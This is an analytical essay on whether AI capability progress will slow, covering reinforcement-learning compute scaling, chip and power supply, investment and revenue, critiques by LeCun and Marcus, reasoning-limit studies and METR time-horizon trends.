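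### When reinforcement learning stops being cheap

If pretraining fades, progress depends more on reinforcement learning (RL), which uses little human text but a great deal of compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, estimated how much compute it needs in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). He used two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show how accuracy rose with RL training compute and with inference compute. Both plot compute on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same distance. The line for RL was about half as steep, so an improvement that takes 100 times the inference compute takes about 10,000 times the RL compute.

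Ord then asked how much more inference or RL compute would match the step from one numbered GPT model to the next, which had traditionally taken about 100 times the training compute. Earlier research suggested that 1,000 times the inference compute gives a similar gain. RL requires twice as many tenfold increases as inference does, so it would need $1{,}000^2$, or a million, times the compute.

That number depends heavily on the exchange rate between training and inference. Epoch AI reports that a tenfold increase in one can replace roughly a tenfold increase in the other. At that rate, the GPT-sized step takes 100 times the inference compute and only 10,000 times the RL compute. The slope is uncertain too, since it comes from early reasoning models and a narrow set of tests. But if RL compute grew 4.5-fold a year, even a 10,000-fold increase would take about six years, and a millionfold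 increase would take about nine.

Reasoning models improved so fast partly because developers began with very little RL. When RL takes 1% of a training budget, a company can increase it fiftyfold without spending more overall by raising its share to 50%. The company can do this only once, and after that RL compute can grow no faster than the budget. By 2025 there were already reports that post-training would soon use as much compute as pretraining.

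The forum post from early 2026 that forecast a slower pace relies on this mechanism. It predicted that METR's time horizons would go back from doubling every three and a half months to doubling every seven, in 2026 or 2027. Growth would fall from about elevenfold a year to a little over threefold. That would be a large slowdown but far from a plateau, since after two years models could still handle tasks more than ten times as long. METR's finding in November that abilities relevant to AI research were still rising fast does not suggest that the slowdown has begun.

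A stronger reason to expect a stop comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), they used more than 400,000 hours of processor time on RL experiments and found that results follow an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, with a ceiling. In slightly simplified notation:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{k}}$$

$R$ is the share of test problems the model solves after RL training with compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the share it solved beforehand. $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling on $R$, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is. In an invented example with $k = 1$, a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and makes half of its eventual gain after 1,000 hours of processor time.

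| Processor hours | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 100 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 56% |
| 100,000 | 59.6% |

The last tenfold increase adds less than four percentage points, and no amount of further training would take the model past 60%. The fitted ceilings matter because they were below 100%, the point by which any success rate must level off.

However, each ceiling is specific to a starting model, training method and set of problems. Khatri and colleagues found that larger models and longer reasoning raised the ceiling, and that some training methods had higher ceilings than others. Many of the other choices they tested affected only how quickly a model approached its ceiling. A developer who sees a run flattening can therefore start again with a better model or method. The sigmoid is a good reason to expect individual training runs to stop improving, but progress across the field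 would stop only if developers ran out of ways to raise the ceiling, perhaps because of limits in the models themselves.

### Chips and electricity

Better starting models and more RL both require chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the world's installed AI computing capacity was growing 2.3 times a year, about half as fast as the compute in the largest training runs. The runs could outgrow the supply of chips because even the largest used only about 2.5% of installed capacity. But at those rates that share roughly doubles every year and would reach half of all capacity around 2030. After that, the largest runs could grow little faster than the supply of chips.

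Developers can't do much about this by training for longer. A run that lasts too long risks being overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and methods, and Epoch AI cites reports that frontier training runs have settled at around two months. Better chips will help, but performance per dollar has improved by only about 1.3 times a year. Most of the growth in training compute has come from using more chips at once.

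Epoch AI projects that the largest training runs will need about 10 gigawatts of power by 2030, an amount only the largest power plants can generate. For comparison, Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the power capacity of all AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts. Epoch AI acknowledges that runs beyond a few gigawatts may be impossible to organise in time, but it thinks developers can probably manage by spreading each run over several data centres and adding off-grid power from gas generators or from solar panels with batteries.

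The forecast is less certain where it depends on public consent. Constantin reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the American elections of November 2026. These votes matter for the whole industry because Epoch AI estimates that over 70% of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Developers can look for other sites, but that takes time, and a delay of a year or two in building data centres would delay the training runs planned for them.

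Another worry is that chips busy summarising emails for hundreds of millions of people aren't available to train frontier models. Answering users takes about 60–80% of the compute at large AI developers. But Epoch AI argues that heavy use makes it more worthwhile to train better models. For example, a company might use 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on answering users. If ten times as much training compute lets a model give equally good answers with a tenth of the compute, the company could use 10 units on each, for a total of 20 instead of 101. More routine writing would then be a reason to train better models, at least while that trade-off lasts.

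### Who pays, and what they need to see

Developers' budgets determine how many of these obstacles they can overcome. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier and almost as much as in all of 2024. Over the first nine months of 2026, their capital expenditures came to 2.3% of American GDP, up from 1.33% in 2025. The closest precedent may be the building of the railroads after the Civil War.

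Growth at this speed can't last long. If the share of GDP doubled every year from 2.3%, it would pass 9% in 2028 and 18% in 2029. Analysts expect the five companies to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027, but the companies are already spending at a rate of $920 billion a year, so spending may rise much more slowly under that forecast than in 2026.

The companies are also running out of their own money. In 2025 they could pay for data centres out of their profits. Four of the five, all except Microsoft, now have capital expenditures larger than their operating cash flow, which had never happened to Google in its 22 years as a public company. Understanding AI reports that the companies have turned to debt and share sales. They therefore depend more on outside investors than they did a year ago, and those investors may be growing more cautious. OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion in its latest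 round and got $11 billion.

The AI100 panel writes, in a passage that Constantin quotes, that "AI is not yet paying its way." The panel found that AI's economic impact doesn't yet appear in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. But according to Understanding AI, the AI industry was earning revenue at a rate of $345 billion a year in October 2026, 4.2 times as much as a year earlier. That is about 38% of the five companies' annual rate of spending, up from about 19% in autumn 2025. The comparison is rough, since the revenue is for the whole industry and the spending is for only five companies. Revenue also isn't profit, though data centres keep earning for years after their owners have paid for them. Still, revenue is growing faster than spending, which is the opposite of what one would expect if a bubble were about to burst.

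The companies that train the models could need only modest growth to cover their costs. Anthropic's revenue reached a rate of $81 billion a year in October, up from $9 billion at the start of 2026. Understanding AI cites a calculation by the research firm Exponential View that this revenue needs to grow about 2% a month through 2030 to cover the company's costs. That is 27% a year, which would bring revenue to about 2.7 times its October level by the end of 2030. The calculation's accuracy depends on its forecast of costs, and the cost of training a frontier model has been multiplying by about 2.5 each year.

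Ramp, a company that processes business payments, found that 45% of 85,000 sampled customers pay for Anthropic's services. That share has barely risen since July, and OpenAI's has been flat since mid-2025. Revenue has kept rising because existing customers buy more. Those who were paying Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025 spent about ten times as much a year later, largely on its programming tool Claude Code. Understanding AI suggests that keeping up this pace may take several more products as important as Claude Code in the coming months.

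Investors would put in much more money only if they believed that AI would change a good part of office work. Epoch AI estimates that doubling workers' output on half of all tasks that people can do remotely would raise GDP by 7–10%. Investors can pay for data centres years before they see any of those gains. Because this spending rests on expectations, the boom can last longer without returns, but it is also more fragile if investors lose confidence.

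### How a slowdown could become a stop

A shortage of any one input mostly slows the growth of compute. The next table shows how much longer a hundredfold increase in the largest training run would then take. By the Chinchilla law, an increase of that size roughly halves the reducible loss.

| What happens | Growth in compute per year | Time for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| The trend since 2010 continues | 4.5 times | 3 years |
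| Training runs grow only as fast as installed AI capacity | 2.3 times | 5½ years |
| Training budgets stop rising, but chips keep getting better value | 1.3 times | 17½ years |
| Training runs stop growing | None | Never |

The second row describes a slowdown, which is likely in some form around 2030 even if nothing goes wrong. In the third row, scaling adds so little each year that progress would plateau unless better methods made up the difference. Better methods might do so, since a more efficient method has the same effect as extra compute, and AI itself may help researchers find one. But Epoch AI points to some evidence that researchers need growing amounts of compute to develop new methods. If so, frozen budgets would slow the development of better methods too.

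Shortages of text or electricity lead to the third row only indirectly, most plausibly through investors. Suppose that larger models disappoint because good data is scarce and RL has become expensive. Investors then doubt that the next training run will pay for itself, and developers train a smaller model or none at all. The next models improve even less, which seems to confirm the doubts. In this way, a moderate slowdown could become a stall without any technical limit forcing it.

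In that world, according to Epoch AI, companies might pull back from training and put their money into lower-cost inference, earning most of their returns from tools at close to existing levels of ability. This closely matches the plateau scenario. It could happen without a crash, because a company can stop paying for larger training runs while its sales of drafting and summarising tools keep growing, but investors would have to conclude that better models are no longer worth the cost. OpenAI's disappointing funding round is a small sign in that direction. However, spending on data centres has more than doubled in a year and AI revenue has quadrupled, so investors are still putting most of their money on better models.

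## The argument that language models cannot learn to reason reliably

If language models are the wrong kind of system for reasoning, more text, chips and money would not prevent a plateau. Two well-known critics hold versions of this view. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award in 2018 and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded the company AMI Labs, argues that text can't teach a model how the physical world works. Gary Marcus argues that neural networks, the systems on which language models are built, are unreliable on cases unlike their training data. He credits many recent gains to ordinary programming that companies have added around the networks.

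### LeCun on text and the physical world

LeCun considers language models a dead end, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). His latest argument begins with some arithmetic, which appears in IT Home's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). He puts nearly all the public text on the internet at 20 to 30 trillion tokens. At about three bytes per token, that is somewhat under 100 terabytes, and a person would need thousands of years to read it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes per second:

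$$16{,}000 \text{ hours} \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds per hour} \times 2 \text{ MB per second} \approx 115 \text{ TB}$$

By age four, a child has taken in about as much raw data through the eyes as the largest models get from text. LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, because it covers only a narrow, abstract part of what people know.

The arithmetic is weaker than it looks, partly because LeCun's figure for public text is about a tenth of the 300 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. More importantly, bytes are a poor measure of how much anyone can learn. One second of vision is nearly identical to the next, whereas a physics textbook condenses centuries of observation into a few hundred pages. People blind from birth also learn to reason, though they still explore the world by touch and movement.

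LeCun also argues, independently of the byte count, that language models don't reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). AMI Labs is building world models, systems that predict how a situation will change, using a design called Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. These systems predict a compact description of what will happen and ignore fine detail. To decide whether to push a glass off a table, for example, a system needs to predict that the glass will break, but not the shape of each piece.

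LeCun accepts that prediction works very well for code and mathematics, but he says the real world is far less predictable. His view is therefore compatible with years of further progress on tasks whose answers can be checked, and it is mainly a forecast about robots, factories and other physical work.

Even there, the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra briefly led a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built for robotics. Earlier language models could break a chore into steps but left the movements to another system, while Astra could specify the exact positions of a robot's gripper. But it had to pause for seconds before each movement, which is too slow for most robotic work. Astra's success counts against the claim that language models can't deal with physical space. It doesn't refute the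 weaker claim that text alone is insufficient, since Astra can also work from images.

### Marcus on unfamiliar cases and added rules

In an interview with Leah Hoffmann for *Communications of the ACM*, Marcus describes language models as function approximators. A function pairs each input with an output, and training adjusts a network to approximate one from examples. Marcus thinks these models approximate the way people use language extremely well, but he worries about cases unlike the examples. A network that has learned multiplication from examples might do well on four-digit numbers and badly on twelve-digit ones, whereas a program that applies the schoolbook rule works at any length.

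Marcus therefore favours neurosymbolic AI, in which a network recognises patterns and explicit rules handle planning and logic. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call this the most promising path to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning. In an interview published on November 7, 2026, Marcus said that companies have been surrounding their models with traditional programming since late 2023 and don't want to admit it (Infobae, *“La gran mentira” de la IA*, 2026). He dismisses these additions as patches and thinks the field has to start from scratch.

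Many researchers share his doubts about scaling. Infobae cites a March 2025 survey of 475 specialists from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. But someone can hold that view and still expect models to improve a great deal, and the survey predates most of the progress in reasoning models.

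In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a recent Tufts University study that gives some idea of what explicit rules can add. Robots had to stack blocks according to the rules of a puzzle. With three blocks, a network combined with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, while the best robot model that used only a network succeeded 34% of the time. With four blocks, which none of the systems had practised, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the others never did. Marcus acknowledges, however, that the researchers built the hybrid for this particular purpose.

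In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested a rule-based program with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, at $0.000035 per task. Combining it with a neural system worked better than using either alone. These results make a reasonable case for hybrids, but they don't show that networks have stopped improving.

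### Why accuracy collapsed on larger puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, reports the best-known experiment on the limits of reasoning models. They used puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $N$ discs takes $2^N - 1$ moves, so seven discs need 127 moves and ten need 1,023.

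According to Tech Brew (2025), the team tested reasoning models including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking and DeepSeek R1. Standard language models did better on the simplest puzzles, and reasoning models did better on moderately complex ones. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed completely. Dubach, in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, highlights two odder findings. The models wrote out more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but began to write less as the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed. Giving the models the solution algorithm also didn't help.

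Critics replied that the test measured how much a model could write. A 15-disc solution has 32,767 moves, and a model asked to list them all may run out of space. *The Illusion of Thinking* answers that the Hanoi collapse began at seven or eight discs, well within the models' output limits. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 with eight discs and within the first 100 moves with ten. The team also dropped puzzles of more than 12 discs.

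Small errors add up, so a collapse in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model has lost track of the puzzle. A model with a 99.9% chance of getting each move right would solve a seven-disc puzzle 88% of the time, a ten-disc puzzle 36% of the time and a twelve-disc puzzle less than 2% of the time. But the timing of the errors suggests that the models made more errors per move on larger puzzles, as Marcus would expect. If the error rate per move were the same in every puzzle, a model that made its first mistake around move 40 on average would finish the 63 moves of a six-disc puzzle only about a fifth of the time, yet accuracy hadn't begun to collapse at six discs.

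A more damaging objection concerns another of the puzzles, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, but Apple counted the models' failures to solve it as errors. This invalidates the results for the larger River Crossing puzzles, though not for the Tower of Hanoi.

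In a further test, reported in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Claude Opus 4, o3 and other models were asked for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi. They got it right with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The comment also argues that the number of moves is a bad measure of a puzzle's difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while a much shorter puzzle can require a search through many options.

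Marcus points out that a widely shared critique of Apple's paper, an earlier version of this comment, began as a joke, that an AI system generated it, and that it contained errors. Its origins are a reason to check its claims, but anyone can verify whether a boat puzzle has a solution or whether a program prints the right moves. The programming test does have a weakness, because a model could have recalled the Hanoi algorithm, which textbooks have printed for decades.

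Apple's results and the programming test are fairly consistent. The models of early 2025 knew the procedure but couldn't carry it out by hand for hundreds of steps, which also explains why supplying the algorithm didn't help. Most people would lose their place too, and would use a computer if they had one. The experiment is good evidence that those models were unreliable at long calculations without tools, but it can't show that later models must be unreliable too.

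### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A plateau becomes more likely if reinforcement learning (RL) can only bring out what a model already knows. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

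$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose a model takes a test with one easy problem and one hard one. Before RL, it solves the easy problem in 30% of attempts and the hard one in 2%. After RL, it solves the easy problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the hard one. The table shows the average over the two problems.

| Attempts per problem | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
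| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

RL has made the model far better for someone who wants a single answer, but also removed a rare success that the original model would have reached eventually.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models trained with RL did better when both had one or a few attempts, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when both had many. The original models were already fairly likely to produce the reasoning that led the RL-trained models to correct answers. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's output added new abilities.

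A high pass@k can be misleading, though, because a model that makes enough attempts will sometimes be right by luck. Answers on the AIME, the mathematics exam from OpenAI's tests of o1, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both its working and its answer were correct. By that measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead even with many attempts. But guessing can't account for the whole effect, because Yue and colleagues had checked some of the working by hand and found valid solutions among the original models' successes that looked lucky.

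Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia questioned whether earlier experiments had trained models for long enough. In *ProRL*, they gave a small model more than 2,000 steps of RL on a wide mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the original never solved, however many attempts it had. The gains were greatest on tasks where the original model was weak.

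Together these studies suggest that RL often sharpens existing abilities, especially when the training is short and the tasks are familiar, but can also add new ones. They used fairly small open models, so the results are weak evidence of how far a frontier company can push the method. The distinction between sharpening and adding abilities may also matter less than it seems, because a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts is useless to someone who can't recognise the correct attempt. Raising that rate to 90% gives them an ability they didn't have before.

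### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some arguments against language models are mathematical rather than experimental. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, give proofs that every language model must get some answers wrong, however large it is. One proof uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

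Write all the models in a list and all the possible inputs in another. Then define the correct answer to the first input as something other than what the first model answers, the correct answer to the second input as something other than what the second model answers, and so on. With three models, it might look like this:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
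| Model 2 | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | **No** |
| Correct answer, by definition | No | No | Yes |

Every model on the list gets at least one answer wrong, and the same construction works for an infinite list. But the "correct" answers are chosen only to contradict the models, and nobody needs a system that can give them. A computer could also produce those answers by following the same construction, so the theorem shows only that for any such list there is a task no model on it gets entirely right, not that some task is beyond all programs.

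Mohsin and colleagues also prove that any model makes infinitely many errors on the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever finish running. If a model made only finitely many errors, a programmer could store the right answers to those cases in a table and use the model for everything else. The table and model together would solve the halting problem, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can.

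An infinite number of errors can still be a tiny share of all cases. A model that was wrong once in every billion questions would make infinitely many errors over an infinite set of questions, and most people would call it very reliable. A programmer usually wants to know whether one particular loop will end, which is often easy to work out. Mohsin and colleagues note that people do ask models such questions, but a model can respond that it can't determine the answer.

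Mohsin and colleagues stress that their results hold whatever a model's design, and a neurosymbolic hybrid or a world model couldn't solve the halting problem either. The theorems therefore don't support LeCun or Marcus over the companies they criticise. The same limits applied to GPT-4o and to the far stronger models of 2026, so they can't be used to judge how much room for improvement remains.

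Mohsin and colleagues also argue that training a model to predict likely text rewards fluent continuations rather than logical ones. That is a fair criticism of pretraining, but RL on checkable tasks rewards correct results, so the argument applies to only part of how companies now train models.

### How the view fares against the results of 2026

The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't reason. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. OpenAI's system wrote many of these in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A long proof that passes has no invalid steps, although people still have to confirm that the formal statement means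 what they intended. Some of the other results are less certain, such as the candidate refutations of a well-known conjecture about computing time.

In October LeCun said that today's AI mainly combines and repeats existing human knowledge (Seoul Shinmun, 2026). Gebru and Bender similarly complained that the summer's results were less novel than they looked. But most human proofs also combine known techniques. If recombination is enough to settle open problems, it isn't much of a limit on reasoning.

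The proofs are weaker evidence that the model reasons reliably. A published proof may be the one success among thousands of attempts, with Lean rejecting the failures. This resembles a high pass@k combined with a perfect way of picking out the correct attempt. It shows that the whole system can be trusted on problems of this kind, but not that the model would usually be right on its own.

The abstract games in ARC-AGI-3 test Marcus's point about unfamiliar cases more directly, because the models have never seen them and memorised solutions are of little use. Infobae reports that the best score rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November, with the same minimal harness. A limit built into this kind of system should have kept the score low, unless these games don't test for it.

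Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive and argued that, in a sense, it supports his own position. ARC Prize had found that Astra kept compact notes on the games as it played. In one game it recorded the level, the position of a hub, the lengths of the moving parts and what each control did. Marcus considers these notes a symbolic world model, which he has spent nearly a decade asking for. He doesn't know how robust the ability is, and he expects Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer. As far as he knew in September, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks in a bet he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024.

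The games were new to the model, so nobody could have written those notes in advance. Marcus can reasonably call the result symbolic, and a defender of language models can reasonably reply that a network learned to produce it. Both now agree that the system can do something Marcus had doubted networks would do unaided.

### Whether a model with tools is still a language model

Part of the remaining dispute is about how much credit belongs to the model rather than the conventional software around it. A study by two universities, cited by Infobae, estimated that 98.4% of the code in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out. But the number of lines doesn't measure how much each part contributes, and much of that infrastructure handles permissions and memory, not reasoning.

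Comparing scores with either the model or the harness held fixed is more informative. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the minimal harness and 99.1% with one adapted to its memory features. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 went from 79.3% to 97.7%. These large gains came from the harness alone, so Marcus is right that it matters. However, the rise from 0.5% to 81.2% came with no change of harness, and no harness could have helped the March models much.

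The harness around a model can also shrink as the model improves. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July that with each new model his team deletes instructions and code it no longer needs. Apart from the visual interface, most of what remains is for security, permissions and automatic checks. If added programming were making up for a network that had stopped improving, one would expect the team to keep adding more.

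Fixed rules are still the better choice when a single mistake is unacceptable. In 2024, OpenAI wanted a model's answers to follow an exact format every time. Training got the model to 93% on the company's test, and it reached 100% only after OpenAI added a rule that made any other format impossible. A company that never wants to refund more than $500 can likewise set the cap in its payment software rather than rely on the model to follow an instruction.

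A buyer can treat the model and its tools as one system, but someone forecasting the network's abilities has to separate them. This kind of help works only where someone can state the rule. A program can cap a refund or check a proof, but it can't tell whether the minutes of a heated meeting are fair to everyone who spoke. Marcus suggests that formal checking may reach its limits on less formal problems, which is where his case is strongest.

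## The argument that progress will continue or speed up

Frontier models still improved quickly in 2026 on most of the measures that researchers follow, despite the many shortages and design flaws that critics can name. The simplest argument for further progress is that these trends show no sign of slowing. A bolder argument is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, which would make progress faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Most people who share her worries still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months.

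### Time horizons from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

Early in 2026, METR re-estimated its time horizons using 228 tasks instead of 170. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. The table shows the new estimates for some leading models, along with the figure Lee reported for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
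| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

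Models then outgrew the tasks, so METR added much longer ones in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information's account of that update, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks frontier models can complete still doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to the same article.

A horizon that doubles every $T$ months grows in a year by a factor of

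$$2^{12/T}$$

Small differences in doubling time therefore make a large difference to the yearly growth.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, as of early 2026 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024, as of early 2026 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The 89-day estimate is based on the fewest models and came before most of the 2026 releases. The November rate fits the later models fairly well. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra. Even the slowest rate in the table would make horizons almost 50 times as long in three years, so a plateau would be a sharp break from the growth METR has measured since 2019.

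### What could be wrong with METR's chart

METR timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the early 2026 suite and relied on estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for this, taking account of people who had failed a task, tasks that only one or two people had finished, and tasks that nobody had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

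The horizons themselves moved much more. Counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. But if people really needed twice as long as METR thinks on every task, every model's horizon would be twice as long too, and the time between doublings would stay the same. Only an error that varies with task length can change the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger professionals for its harder tasks, which would cause such an error. Their fast times would make the hardest tasks look too short, so METR would be underestimating how quickly models are catching up with a typical professional.

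The trend also has a statistical problem, because METR's method assumes that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for models by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and fits a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for a model than a 2-minute one. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

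This casts some doubt on the very fast growth that METR found from 2024 onwards, because models crossed much of the easy stretch that year. But it can't explain the growth since February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that stretch with a one-hour horizon. Astra's horizon of a working week is about 40 times longer, which is a little over five doublings in 18 months, or again one every three and a half months. However, Fithian used the old tasks, so the relation between time and difficulty could change again for tasks that take several days.

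Marcus's complaint that 50% is a low bar has some merit too. But a model with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks the model consistently completes can rely on it for those.

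The 80% horizon is a better test of reliability, and it barely moved for several months in 2025. GPT-5 raised the record from 20 minutes to 25, and The Decoder reported 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November. Meanwhile, the 50% record on the same tasks more than doubled. METR has answered that the two trends are very similar, which is true over several years but clearly not over every half-year.

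The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. METR agrees that they are much cleaner than most paid work. Its studies found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results looked substantially worse when people judged the whole product instead of running an automatic test. METR replies that horizons in other fields follow similar exponential trends, only at different levels. If messy work is ten times as hard for models, and horizons grow tenfold a year, then messy work lags about a year behind the chart, or two years if it is a hundred times as hard.

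Naam disputes that real work follows the same trend. He used ECI scores to estimate METR's 80% horizon for the best models on September 1, 2026, and got 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for the 80% horizon on research tasks inside OpenAI. When he instead used the models that OpenAI's staff were working with, the gap was still 33-fold, and he says it widens every month.

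Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from another index, though, and METR never measured it. The 80% bar also favors his argument, because some of the tasks researchers give agents may be impossible. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. In an addendum, Naam discusses this problem and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the companies he studied. The agents in OpenAI's research teams have improved a good deal at lower success rates. OpenAI reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. Naam has good evidence that METR's chart overstates what models can be trusted to do at work.

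### A steadier measure of progress

Progress looks less dramatic on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's figures, gives Epoch AI's estimate that frontier models have gained 14 ECI points a year since late 2024. Suppose the best model scores 50% on some benchmark, and scores rise with ECI along a logistic curve with slope $s = 0.2$ per point. A year later, the best model would score 94%.

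A linear gain of 14 points a year on the ECI can describe the same progress as exponential growth in time horizons. At the November rate, one doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about four points on the index, so a constant yearly gain is compatible with models taking on tasks ten times as long each year.

The steadiness of the line counts against a plateau and, to a lesser extent, against the view that progress has already sped up. thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Individual benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 can't settle whether progress has sped up, because scores on any one test rise steeply as models pass its level of difficulty, even when their underlying progress is steady.

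### Earlier predictions of a plateau

The trend has also continued after several claims that it was ending. In March 2022, Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that larger models predicted text better without gaining real comprehension, and that developers might already be facing diminishing returns. According to Lee's summary of METR's figures, GPT-3.5 could do tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds, while GPT-4, released a year after the essay, could do tasks that took four minutes. Marcus's criticism of unreliable reasoning has held up much better than his suggestion that scaling was nearly finished.

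In November 2024, journalists reported that larger models were disappointing the companies that had trained them. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next big model, known internally as Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. These reports may well have been right about pretraining, but many readers wrongly took them as a sign that progress in general was ending. Reinforcement learning was about to take over as the main source of gains. OpenAI had already previewed o1, which reached a horizon of about 40 minutes when the full version came out that December, and o3 reached two hours the following April.

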